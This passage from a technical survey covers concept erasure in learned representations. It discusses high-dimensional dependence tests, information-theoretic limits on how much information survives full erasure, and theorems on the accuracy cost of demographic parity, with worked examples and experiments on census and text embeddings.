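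In one of Chakraborty and Zhang's simulations, each example in the first group has 200 independent standard normal coordinates. In the second group, half of the coordinates are instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, and these values reveal which group an example belongs to, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. With 50 examples per group, however, tests based on energy distance and MMD detected a difference less than 5% of the time, no more often than their false alarm rate.

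Chakraborty and Zhang propose replacing the Euclidean distance with

√(Σⱼ |Rⱼ − Rⱼ′|)

The quantity under the root is now a sum of one-dimensional distances instead of squared differences, so the expansion above produces a sum of one-dimensional energy distances. These are sensitive to any difference in the distribution of a single coordinate. The new test detected the coin flips every time.

The new test still misses differences that appear only when coordinates are combined. In another simulation, the coordinates come in pairs with a correlation of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With 200 coordinates, the test detected this difference about 6% of the time. Given the correct pairs, it succeeded every time. An auditor of a BERT vector would not know which coordinates to pair. There are 294,528 possible pairs, and dividing the coordinates into pairs tests only 384 of them. Larger groups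 don't solve the problem either, because any division that splits a secret subset of bits would miss that subset's parity.

### Bandwidth and the meaning of a small value

In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) point out that kernel tests can lose power as the dimension d grows because MMD itself may shrink, even though the error in estimating it shrinks like 1/√n for any d. They argue that a fair comparison across dimensions keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the groups fixed.

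For example, take two normal groups whose coordinates all have variance 1 and whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate. The best adversary is 69% accurate for every d. With a Gaussian kernel of width s, their calculation gives

MMD² ≈ 1 / [s² (1 + 2/s²)^(d/2 + 1)]

The best kernel width is s = √d, but even then the measure is only 0.0005 when d = 768. It falls to 0.000002 at a width of 768 and to about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ at a width of 1. If the kernel is too narrow, the similarity between any two examples is close to zero, and so is the measure.

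A common rule sets the kernel width to the median distance between examples, which grows like √d. In Reddi and colleagues' simulations with normal data, this rule worked best, but power still fell as d grew. When the groups had Laplace distributions and the kernel was also Laplace, the same rule made MMD shrink exponentially with d, and much wider kernels worked better.

A difference between groups can be detectable even when the MMD is small, because random variation in the estimate also shrinks. In the normal example with d = 768 and the best width, about 200 examples per group are enough for 80% power, and this number grows only like √d. But the size of the MMD can mislead when it is read as a measure of leakage. Suppose one coordinate has standard deviation 1 in one group and 3 in the other, and the remaining 767 are standard normal in both. An adversary who looks at that coordinate can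 identify the group with 74% accuracy. A kernel of width 2 gives an MMD² of 0.17 on that coordinate alone, but a kernel of width √768 gives 0.00003 on the whole vector, and an auditor needs roughly 3,000 examples per group to distinguish this reliably from zero. The auditor therefore needs to compare MMD² with the values that arise by chance, which a permutation test estimates by shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing MMD².

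### More data reveals higher moments

An auditor of text embeddings may have hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than the theorems of Zhu and colleagues cover. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out what MMD detects as the total sample size N grows with d. If N grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects differences in means and total variance. MMD mainly detects differences in means and covariances if N grows more slowly than d^(3/2), and in the first four moments if N grows more slowly than d^(7/2).

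For d = 768, these three powers are about 28, 21,000 and 13 billion. They describe rates of growth, not exact thresholds, but they suggest that even the 397,340 biographies would mainly reveal differences up to the fourth moment. The integer sets from number theory give an example of dependence that could go undetected. Suppose the same construction splits the integers from 0 to 31 between the groups, and each coordinate is drawn independently from its group's set. The first four moments agree, so MMD should have little power at this sample size, even though any single coordinate determines A.

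Some newer tests are better at detecting particular kinds of dependence. In simulations, *A Powerful Bootstrap Test of Independence in High Dimensions* (2025) finds that its test always beats distance covariance when the dependence follows a cosine, a pattern similar to the earlier sine example. For other patterns, its test usually does better when the dependence involves only a few coordinates, while distance covariance does better when the dependence is spread over many.

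*Spectral analysis of large dimensional Chatterjee's rank correlation matrix* (2025) tests whether the coordinates of a single vector are independent. With 50 examples and 50 coordinates, its main test detected one irregular kind of dependence 90% of the time, while existing tests detected it at most 13% of the time. With 300 examples and 300 coordinates, distance covariance detected it 84% of the time.

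The linear approximation can also fail for heavy-tailed data, according to *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026), although this depends on the kernel, its bandwidth and the form of the dependence.

None of these tests is powerful against every alternative. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no such test exists if the dimension grows while the sample size stays fixed.

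### Coordinates versus intrinsic dimension

Distances concentrate less when the coordinates are strongly correlated. For normal data with covariance matrix S, the relative spread of the squared distance is √(2/k), where

k = (tr S)² / tr(S²)

If all coordinates are independent with equal variance, k = d. But if ten directions of a 768-dimensional vector share 90% of the variance equally, and the other 758 share the rest, k is only about 12. The relative spread is then 40% instead of 5%, and the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

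Zhu and colleagues' simulations show this effect. When they correlated neighbouring coordinates at 0.7 and let the correlation fade with distance, k was about 11 for the 30 coordinates. The power to detect squares rose from 35% to 82% for distance covariance and from 36% to 92% for HSIC with a Gaussian kernel.

Data may also lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the power of an MMD test then depends on the dimension of the surface, not the number of coordinates. If the surface has dimension m and the densities on it are sufficiently smooth, the smallest squared difference between the densities that the test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−4/(m+8)), where n is the sample size. Halving this difference takes about 23 times as much data when m = 10, but about 10⁵⁸ times as much when m = 768. The kernel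 width must shrink as n grows so that the test compares nearby points, and the median rule does not shrink it this way. The theory also allows for some noise around the surface.

Embeddings near such a surface may therefore escape the worst case if the leak lies along the surface. In the example with ten dominant directions, each of the others has about 0.013% of the total variance. A concept that survives in one of those hardly affects the distances, but an adversary can still read it from that direction alone. The auditor could rescale every direction to equal variance so that none is too small to matter, but this raises k to 768 and makes the distances concentrate again.

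### From simulated dependence to real embeddings

Simulations are useful because the researcher knows the true answer. In the coin-flip example, the groups are perfectly distinguishable, so a test that finds no difference between them has failed.

It is harder to predict how often tests fail this way on real embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used at most 60 examples and 30 coordinates, and in their nonlinear simulations each coordinate of R was paired with a different coordinate of V. A leak of gender from an erased BERT vector may involve only a few directions, and the vector's coordinates may be strongly correlated. High power in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a measure would detect a real leak.

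With real data, by contrast, the true answer is usually unknown. Chakraborty and Zhang compared 368 negative and 93 positive earthquake recordings, each with 512 measurements. Tests based on the usual energy distance and MMD gave p-values of about 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level, while the modified distances gave p-values below 10⁻⁸⁵. The modified tests evidently detected a difference that the usual ones missed, but even if they had detected nothing, the groups might still have differed in how their coordinates combine. An auditor could add a known nonlinear signal to real embeddings and check whether the measure detects it. This would be closer to the real problem, but it would test only the kind of signal the auditor chose.

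## Information limits: how much of a representation can survive full erasure

The obstacles described so far come from computation, restricted adversaries, finite data and insensitive measures. An engineer who faced none of them, knew the joint distribution of X and A exactly, and had unlimited computing power would still have to remove some of the information in X to achieve full independence from A, because part of that information is about A.

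### An upper bound in bits

The chain rule for mutual information splits what R reveals about the pair (X, A) in two ways:

I(R; X) + I(R; A | X) = I(R; A) + I(R; X | A)

If the eraser sees only X, then R adds nothing about A to what X already contains, so I(R; A | X) = 0 and

I(R; X) = I(R; X | A) + I(R; A)

Let X be the original representation, A the concept label, and R the representation after erasure. The information R keeps about X is I(R; X) = I(R; X | A) + I(R; A) − I(R; A | X). Under full independence between R and A, I(R; A) is zero. I(R; X | A) cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known, and I(R; A | X) is never negative. At most H(X | A) bits about X can therefore survive, even if the eraser uses the label.

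Since H(X | A) = H(X) − I(X; A), full erasure destroys at least as many bits about X as X contains about A. For a binary concept, this minimum loss is at most one bit, which suggests that erasure need not remove much information.

The actual loss can be much larger than the bound implies. In the earlier example, X is 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. X carries 1 bit, of which only 0.03 bits are about A, so the bound allows 0.97 bits to survive. But an eraser without access to the label must remove all the information in X to achieve full independence. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) notes that there are many such cases, and relaxes the independence requirement for this reason.

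An eraser with access to the label can keep more information here. The one described earlier, which moves a third of the ones in one group and a third of the zeros in the other to 0.5, keeps 0.8 bits. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (Zamani and Skoglund, 2024) shows more generally that an eraser with the label can keep some information about X unless A determines X completely.

If the eraser does not use the label, some information about X can survive full erasure exactly when some non-constant function f(X) has the same mean in every group. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) prove this for finite X and A in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*. Given such an f, we can shift it so that its mean is zero in every group, then have the eraser output 1 with probability ½ + c·f(x) and 0 otherwise, where c is positive and small enough to keep this probability between 0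 and 1. The output is then 1 half the time in every group, but it still depends on X. If A has k values, equal means impose k linear equations on the shifted f, so a suitable f always exists when X has more than k possible values. The 60/40 example has two groups and only two values of X, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

### The privacy funnel

An engineer who tolerates a small leak can keep more of X. Let ε(t) be the smallest value of I(R; A) that any label-free eraser can achieve while keeping I(R; X) at or above t bits. Calmon and colleagues call this function the privacy funnel and prove that

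max(t − H(X | A), 0) ≤ ε(t) ≤ t · I(X; A) / H(X)

The lower bound follows from the identity above because at most H(X | A) of the t retained bits can be free of A, and the rest must be about A. A simple eraser achieves the upper bound by outputting X unchanged with probability t/H(X) and a blank otherwise. It retains a fraction t/H(X) of the information in X and reveals the same fraction of X's information about A.

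Both bounds are attainable. Suppose X consists of A and an independent variable W. An eraser can output W, which keeps all H(X | A) bits and reveals nothing about A. It can keep more by sometimes outputting A as well, but every additional bit is then a bit about A. Now suppose A determines X, as when A is a person's exact age and X is only their decade of birth. Every bit that R keeps about X is then also a bit about A, so an R that reveals nothing about A keeps nothing about X.

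The funnel is convex, so each additional bit kept about X reveals at least as much about A as the one before. The first fraction of a bit can reveal very little. In the 60/40 example, requiring full independence from A leaves no information about X, but an eraser that outputs X for a random 10% of inputs and a blank for the rest keeps 0.1 bits about X. It reveals 0.003 bits about A, and the best adversary is right 51% of the time.

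### Groups that share no vectors

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) look for erasers that reach the bound of H(X | A) bits exactly. They assume that X and R each have finitely many possible values, that X has more possible values than A, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. The last assumption means that X determines A, so an eraser that sees only X can still work out the group.

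If X is equally likely to be any of four points, and the concept A is 0 for x₁ and x₂ and 1 for x₃ and x₄, then X carries 2 bits, one of which is the value of A. An eraser that maps x₁ and x₃ to r₁, and x₂ and x₄ to r₂, outputs r₁ or r₂ with equal probability for either value of A. The output therefore reveals nothing about A and keeps 1 bit of information about X, which equals H(X | A).

The same method works whenever the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning they assign the same list of probabilities to different points. The eraser matches points of equal probability across groups and gives each matched set its own output. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this a perfect erasure function. Within each group it is one-to-one, so R and A together determine X and no other information is lost.

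If the probabilities in the second group are changed to ¾ and ¼, H(X | A) is the average of 1 bit and 0.811 bits, or 0.906 bits. But a deterministic eraser can no longer keep any information. It can only merge points, so an output's probability is 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 in the second. Full erasure requires the two probabilities to be equal, which is possible only at 0 and 1, so the output must be constant.

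For such cases, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a random eraser. They choose a target distribution Q for R and divide the probability of each point among the values of R so that every group ends up with distribution Q. Such a division is called a coupling of the group's distribution P_a with Q. It keeps

I(R; X | A = a) = H(P_a) + H(Q) − H(coupling)

so the best coupling for a given Q is the one with the smallest entropy. Finding this minimum entropy coupling exactly is NP-hard, but the paper cites a fast greedy algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum for two distributions. The target Q is also unknown. The researchers try each group's own distribution, along with candidates from Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate.

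In the example, mapping both groups to (½, ½) keeps 1 bit in the first group. It keeps only 0.311 bits in the second, because half of that group's examples go to an output that x₃ and x₄ share equally. The average is 0.656 bits. Mapping both groups to (¾, ¼) keeps less, 0.561 bits on average.

### Reaching the bound with a random eraser

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the bound is unattainable when the distributions are not permutations of each other. But their argument covers only deterministic erasers, and a random one can reach 0.906 bits in this example if R has three values instead of two. The target is (½, ¼, ¼):

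| Point | Probability within its group | Goes to r₁ | Goes to r₂ | Goes to r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| x₃ | ¾ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| x₄ | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

Both groups have the same distribution over r₁, r₂ and r₃, so R is independent of A. Within each group, every output comes from a single point, so R and A together determine X. This means H(X | R, A) = 0, so the eraser keeps all H(X | A) bits.

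This works for any finite groups that do not overlap. Each group is represented by a line of length 1, divided into one segment per point, with lengths equal to the probabilities. Cutting every line wherever any of them has a boundary gives pieces whose lengths are the same for every group, and each piece lies within a single segment of every line. To erase x, we choose a random position in its segment and output the number of the piece that contains it. In the example, cuts at ½ and ¾ give pieces of length ½, ¼ and ¼. Two groups with n₀ and n₁ points need at most n₀ + n₁ − 1 outputs, which are easy to compute. Minimum entropy coupling is therefore hard only when Q is fixed in advance.

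Information theorists knew that the bound is attainable when X determines A. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) compares erasers that see the label with erasers that don't, and cites earlier bounds for full independence that are exact in this case.

If the groups overlap, a label-free eraser may fall short of H(X | A), but not by much when A has few values. Zamani and Skoglund describe the best eraser as the solution of a linear programme and give a simple lower bound on what it keeps. For a concept with k values, the two bounds together imply that

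H(X) − log₂ k ≤ most bits that can survive ≤ H(X) − I(X; A)

To see where log₂ k comes from, take a binary concept with p = P(A = 1). Independence requires that, among the inputs that lead to any given output, the share with A = 1 is exactly p. Mixing two inputs in the right proportion is enough to achieve this if one indicates A = 1 more strongly than average and the other less strongly. An observer who sees R then has at most two possible inputs to distinguish, so at most one bit of uncertainty remains.

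If all 397,340 biographies have different vectors, a vector drawn at random from the list carries 18.6 bits of information. Making it fully independent of gender requires removing at most 1 bit, and making it independent of the 28 occupations instead requires removing at most 4.8 bits. However, an eraser that removes this little is only a table of pairings for the vectors on the list, and it may pair the biography of a female surgeon with that of a male accountant.

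### Applying the theory to word and text embeddings

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their eraser on synthetic data, where they could compare the results with the theoretical bounds on the funnel. They placed two groups of points at random in three dimensions and drew 10,000 examples from each group. To estimate the information in R, they trained one classifier to predict A and another to identify the original point.

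LEACE and an older linear method kept much of the information about X but also left a lot of information about A. A recent algorithm that optimises the funnel directly performed about as badly. Two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but lost much of the other information by squeezing the points into a small region. The perfect erasure function removed the concept and reached the H(X | A) bound when the groups had equal distributions, whether uniform or Gaussian. When the distributions were unequal, it removed the concept but fell short of the bound, and Bayesian optimisation helped only slightly. The shortfall is consistent with a poorly chosen target Q.

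The researchers then erased gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and religion from online comments that an OpenAI embedding model had turned into vectors of 3,072 numbers. Their method left less information about the concept than every alternative did, and it retained about as much information overall as the nonlinear erasers. Toxicity predictions from the erased comment vectors depended less on religion and were almost as accurate as before erasure.

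The method requires the probability of every vector, but in these experiments the researchers had only samples. They estimated the probabilities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each sample vector and adds up the bumps. They suspect that errors in these estimates slightly reduced utility on the word vectors. Such errors can also undermine the erasure. If the estimated P_a is wrong, the coupling maps the group's true distribution to something other than Q, and the groups may end up with different distributions. The exact guarantee therefore does not carry over to these embeddings, and the low leakage the researchers measured is evidence about the classifiers they trained.

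The assumption that groups share no vectors is also easier to satisfy for a fixed list of items than for an open-ended population. The researchers justify treating word vectors as finite on the grounds that English has finitely many words. But new biographies keep being written, and the eraser would have to infer each writer's group from a previously unseen vector.

### Reconstruction as a test of what survives

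Simai and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities by training an autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the input X into R, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs X from R and the true label A. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between R and A.

A short calculation explains why reconstruction is the right goal. If R is a function of X and independent of A, the identity at the start of this section becomes

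I(R; X) = H(X | A) − H(X | R, A)

The first term on the right does not depend on the eraser, so keeping as much information as possible means making X as predictable as possible from R and A. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, the last term is zero and the eraser reaches the bound. This is the main theorem of Simai and colleagues, stated for discrete variables: if an eraser's output is independent of A and the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, no other deterministic eraser with output independent of A keeps more information.

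*Obliviator*, by contrast, tries to preserve information by maximising the HSIC between R and X. Dividing R by a large constant loses no information, since the division can be reversed, but it brings HSIC close to zero. Two erasers can therefore have equal HSIC and retain different amounts of information. The HSIC penalty on A has the same weakness, because an encoder could reduce it by shrinking R. Simai and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every R to length 1 before computing the penalty.

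The theory assumes that X = f(U, A), where f is one-to-one and U, the remaining content, is independent of A. H(U) bits then survive. For discrete data, these assumptions are equivalent to the conditions for a perfect erasure function. No vector belongs to two groups because f is one-to-one, and the groups' distributions are permutations of each other because U has the same distribution in every group. The example with probabilities (½, ½) and (¾, ¼) violates these assumptions because the two distributions are not permutations of each other, and no deterministic encoder can satisfy both conditions of the theorem there.

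Real content is rarely independent of the concept. Profession, for example, correlates with gender in the biographies. Simai and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which they controlled the dependence. U consisted of three independent standard normal numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂, and A had four equally common values, given by the quartile of

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) · noise

At α = 0, A is independent of U, and at α = 1, U₀ determines A. A fixed random network turned U and A into vectors of 16 numbers, and the encoder compressed each vector to 4 numbers.

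For all nine values of α tested, a neural probe's accuracy on A stayed near the chance level of 25%. U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly predictable from R. Predictions of U₀ gradually worsened as α increased, but most of the information about it survived up to about α = 0.5. The researchers also gave the decoder a different label and compared its output with the vector that the true f would have produced. The mean squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1, whereas leaving the vector unchanged gave an error of about 1.5. In this simulation, the violated assumption reduced how much information survived but did not produce a leak that the probe could find. The setting was favourable, though, because only one of the three content variables depended on A.

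Their theory also covers imperfect reconstruction. If the mean squared reconstruction error is e, and a small change in X changes the recovered U by at most L times as much, then the mean squared error in U is at most L²e. If U has finitely many values that are at least a distance D apart, choosing the nearest one identifies U incorrectly with probability at most 4L²e/D². With L = D = 1 and e = 0.01, this bound is 4%, and if U has 16 equally likely values, at least 3.6 of its 4 bits survive. The guarantee concerns only preservation, so an encoder that copied X unchanged would satisfy it without erasing anything.

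Training on a finite sample may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, so Simai and colleagues used nonlinear probes and dependence tests on held-out data to judge how close they came. Both methods can miss information about the concept that remains in the representation.

### What bits mean for continuous vectors

When X is continuous, H(X | A) is usually infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The bound then rules out nothing. Rounding the coordinates of X makes the bound finite but hardly more useful. A BERT vector with 16 bits per coordinate can carry up to 12,288 bits, and erasing a binary concept need not remove more than one bit of information.

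The amount of information lost is more informative than the amount that remains. If R is independent of A, an observer who sees R still has at least I(X; A) bits of uncertainty about X. This bound also holds for continuous vectors, but it does not indicate whether the lost bits matter. In the first example with four points, an eraser could pair x₁ with x₄ instead of x₃ and still keep exactly 1 bit. Suppose Y is 1 for x₁ and x₃ and 0 for the other two points. The original pairing preserves Y, while the new one leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1 given R.

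The simulation by Simai and colleagues has a continuous version of this problem. At α = 1, A is the quartile of U₀. An eraser could replace U₀ with its rank within that quartile. The rank is independent of A, and together with A it determines U₀ exactly, so the eraser satisfies both conditions of the theorem. Yet without A, the rank explains only about 11% of the variance of U₀, because a middling rank corresponds to four quite different values of U₀, one in each quartile.

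Accounting for such differences requires measuring how far the eraser moves each vector. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Simultaneous optimal transport*, study how to move several distributions at once with a single map. They compare this to factories that make two products and can send out only trucks carrying both, in the proportions that each factory makes. A label-free eraser is restricted in the same way because each x contains some probability from each group, and the eraser has to send both portions to the same place.

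An eraser can always achieve full independence by producing output that does not depend on x, so the question is how much movement is necessary. If the groups share no vectors, the problem separates into one ordinary transport problem per group. The best label-free eraser then needs no more movement than one that uses the label, and the barycentre formulas described earlier apply. If the groups overlap, working without the label can be a severe restriction.

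One of Wang and Zhang's examples shows how severe. Let X lie between 0 and 1, with density 2x in one group and 2 − 2x in the other, and let the groups be equally common. They calculate that moving both groups to a common distribution has a mean squared cost of

E(R − X)² = 1/3 + E[R² − R]

whatever map the eraser uses. This is smallest when R is always ½, so the smallest edit that achieves full independence destroys all the information in X.

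Other erasers keep almost all of it. Reflecting the interval about its midpoint swaps the two groups, so the distance |X − ½| has the same distribution in both. If an eraser outputs this distance, its output R is fully independent of A, and an observer who sees R knows X except for one bit, which side of the midpoint it is on. But the two sides are equally likely, so the best guess of X in squared error is still ½, as it would be without R. The same is true of every fully independent eraser in the example, because the probability that A = 1 given X = x is x, so if R is independent of A, the average of X must be ½ for every value of R.

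Whether |X − ½| is a good representation therefore depends on the task. It determines any label Y that depends only on X's distance from ½, but it is useless for predicting whether X is above or below ½.

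## Task trade-offs: theorems on the accuracy that independence costs

Full independence can force a classifier to make wrong predictions about a task label Y. How many depends on the base rates, the shares of each group for whom Y = 1. Suppose 30% of the men in a dataset and 10% of the women have a high income. A perfectly accurate classifier would predict a high income three times as often for men as for women. A classifier whose input is independent of gender predicts a high income equally often for both, so it must get some people wrong.

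### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let Ŷ = h(R) be the output, 0 or 1, of any classifier h that uses the erased representation. For each group a, define

π_a = P(Y = 1 | A = a), q_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), e_a = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a)

These are the group's base rate, its rate of positive predictions and its error rate. A classifier that makes no mistakes has q_a = π_a, and each mistake adds or removes one positive prediction. The two rates can therefore differ by at most the error rate:

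|π_a − q_a| = |E[Y − Ŷ | A = a]| ≤ E[|Y − Ŷ| | A = a] = e_a

The triangle inequality connects the two base rates through the two rates of positive predictions:

|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − π₁| ≤ e₀ + |q₀ − q₁| + e₁

If R has the same distribution in both groups, so does h(R), and q₀ = q₁. This equality of positive rates is called demographic parity. The middle term disappears, leaving

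e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. The proof assumes only that the eraser's output is independent of the label A. The bound therefore holds even if the eraser has unlimited computing power, exact knowledge of the distribution and access to A.

For approximate independence, the middle term stays. It is the difference between the groups in the probability of a single event, h(R) = 1, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' representations:

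e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − TV(P₀, P₁)

In the income example, the gap is 20 percentage points. Suppose X determines both income and gender, and the eraser reduces X to a single bit that equals 1 for the same share q of men and women. With q = 10%, the bit can identify every high-income woman but only a third of the high-income men, so the error rates are 0% for women and 20% for men. With q = 30%, it can be correct for every man but wrong for 20% of the women. With q = 20%, the error rate can be 10% for each group. The two error rates add up to 20% in every case, which is the minimum.

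The overall error rate can hide this loss of accuracy. If women make up only a tenth of the dataset, setting q = 30% gives an overall error rate of 2%, even though the classifier is wrong about one woman in five.

Suppose the eraser leaves a total variation distance of 0.05. With equally common groups, the best adversary guesses gender with 52.5% accuracy, and the income classifier's error rates for men and women must still add up to at least 15%. The bound reaches zero at a distance of 0.2, where the best adversary is 60% accurate. A perfect income classifier's predictions allow that accuracy, because guessing "man" for a high income and "woman" otherwise is right for 30% of the men and 90% of the women.

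In the extreme case, Y = A, the task is to predict the concept itself, and the gap is 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer attains the bound, because it is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. No eraser can do better, since any useful prediction of Y would also be a prediction of A.

However, the actual error is often higher than the bound. In the earlier example, where X is 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, suppose the task is to predict X. The base-rate gap is 0.2, but an eraser without access to the group label has to discard everything about X. Any classifier's error rates on the two groups then add up to 1, five times the bound.

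### The experiment on census incomes

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and the concept was gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 points. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers, then trained it again with an adversary that tried to predict gender from the last hidden layer. A larger weight on the adversary's loss put more pressure on the network to hide gender.

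| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Errors rose as the predictions became less dependent on gender, which is consistent with the theorem but not required by it. The original network's errors already added up to 27.5%, well above the minimum of 19.7% for perfect independence. Between weights of 5 and 50, the errors rose by 6.5 points while the gap in positive predictions hardly changed. The errors may have risen because adversarial training removed useful information along with gender.

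Zhao and Gordon also prove that independence can have a benefit. They bound the difference between the groups' error rates by the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best classifiers for each group. Erasure reduces the distance, but in the experiment the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points. They attribute the small drop to the other two terms.

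### Predicting a number instead of a category

Zhao extended the bound to regression, where Y is a number such as a salary. Let the error in group a be

ε_a = (E[|Ŷ − Y|^p | A = a])^(1/p)

This is the mean absolute error for p = 1 and the root mean squared error for p = 2. If Ŷ is independent of A, then

ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ W_p(Y₀, Y₁)

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the distributions of the true label in the two groups. W_p is the Wasserstein distance used earlier for barycentres, with movement averaged in the same way as the error.

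The proof has the same structure as before. Within each group a, matching each prediction with its true label is one way to pair the distribution of predictions with the distribution of labels. W_p is the smallest distance that any such pairing achieves, so W_p between these two distributions is at most ε_a. Since both groups have the same distribution of predictions, the triangle inequality gives the result.

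If Y is always 0 or 1, W₁ equals the base-rate gap, and the bound for p = 1 reduces to the classification bound. For numerical labels, W₁ is at least the difference between the groups' average labels, but the bound can be positive even when the averages are equal. For example, if the two groups' labels are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3, W₂ is 2, so the groups' root mean squared errors add up to at least 2. The barycentre map described earlier attains this minimum, with an error of 1 in each group.

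Over the whole population, Zhao's lower bound is W_p multiplied by the smaller group's share. With a 10% minority, the bound is a tenth of W_p, even if the entire loss of accuracy falls on that minority. Zhao's version for noisy labels and approximate independence subtracts twice the errors of the best unconstrained predictors, so with enough noise it becomes negative and places no limit on the predictor.

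Predictions can be made more independent of group membership with little loss of accuracy. In an experiment on law school records, Zhao penalised the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations. This reduced the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions from 0.296 to 0.048, while the sum of the groups' errors stayed at 0.069. A weaker penalty reduced that sum to 0.059, perhaps because the training method also regularised the predictor.

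### Independence may not survive a change of population

These theorems assume a fixed, known data distribution. Full independence is then always possible, and the question is how much accuracy is lost in achieving it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that only a constant representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier under every distribution.

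Their proof is short. If R is not constant, some classifier h(R) gives different answers to different people. Then someone in one group receives a 1 and someone in the other group receives a 0. If the classifier gives both answers within one group, any member of the other group has a counterpart in the first with the opposite answer. If it gives each group a single answer, the two answers must differ, because the classifier is not constant. In a population where half the people are copies of the first person and half are copies of the second, the rate of positive predictions is 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

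This result concerns the order in which the eraser and the distribution are chosen, and it involves no task label or loss of accuracy. A designer who knows the distribution before choosing the eraser can achieve independence, but no useful eraser is safe in every case if the distribution can change afterwards. In the earlier example of two normal groups with mean 0, the sign of X is independent of A, but it would reveal a great deal about A if most new applicants from one group had positive values of X. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a bank whose branches receive applications from different populations.

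The population in their proof is extreme, and a small change in the population causes only a small leak. If the distribution of X within each group moves by at most δ in total variation distance, an eraser that was perfect before leaves the groups' erased distributions at most 2δ apart. With δ = 0.05 and equally common groups, the best adversary is at most 55% accurate. The theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee but allows one for populations close to the original.

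*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee similar performance across subgroups for every distribution, even when a perfect solution exists, because the randomness of a finite sample is enough to create disparities.

### When does the bound have no force?

If the groups have equal base rates, the lower bound on classification errors is zero. When X also determines Y, erasure need not reduce accuracy, because an eraser can output Y, which is independent of A and predicts the task perfectly. When X predicts Y imperfectly, erasure may still reduce accuracy even though the bound is zero. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip in both groups, X equals Y in one group, and X is always 1 in the other. Using X as the prediction gives error rates of 0% and 50%. An eraser without access to A must again discard X completely, which raises the sum of the error rates from 50% to 100%.

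The bound also applies only to the total error, not to the loss caused by erasure. A classifier whose errors already exceed the base-rate gap may lose no accuracy, as the law school experiment suggests. The theorem is most restrictive when the original classifier is very accurate and the groups' base rates differ greatly.

Another reply is that the labels may be biased. Suppose 30% of both men and women truly qualify for a loan, but past decisions recorded two thirds of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 30% for men and 10% for women. A classifier that correctly identifies who is qualified is independent of gender, but its error rates against the recorded labels are 0% for men and 20% for women. These rates sum to exactly the bound, although every apparent error is a mistake in the records.

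Zhao cites a proof by Blum and Stangl (2020) that a fairness constraint can help recover the best classifier from biased labels. The constraint requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups among people with a positive label, which is weaker than full independence. The argument also needs outside evidence of bias, since one cannot tell from the recorded labels alone whether a base-rate gap is real.

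### Independence given the task label

An eraser can avoid the bound if it matches the distribution of R between the two groups only among people with the same Y, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proposes. Every classifier on R then has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups, which is called equalised odds.

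Let Q₁ and Q₀ be the distributions of R among people with positive and negative labels. The distribution of R in group a is a mixture of the two:

P_a = π_a Q₁ + (1 − π_a) Q₀

Subtracting one group from the other gives P₁ − P₀ = (π₁ − π₀)(Q₁ − Q₀), and therefore

TV(P₀, P₁) = |π₀ − π₁| · TV(Q₀, Q₁)

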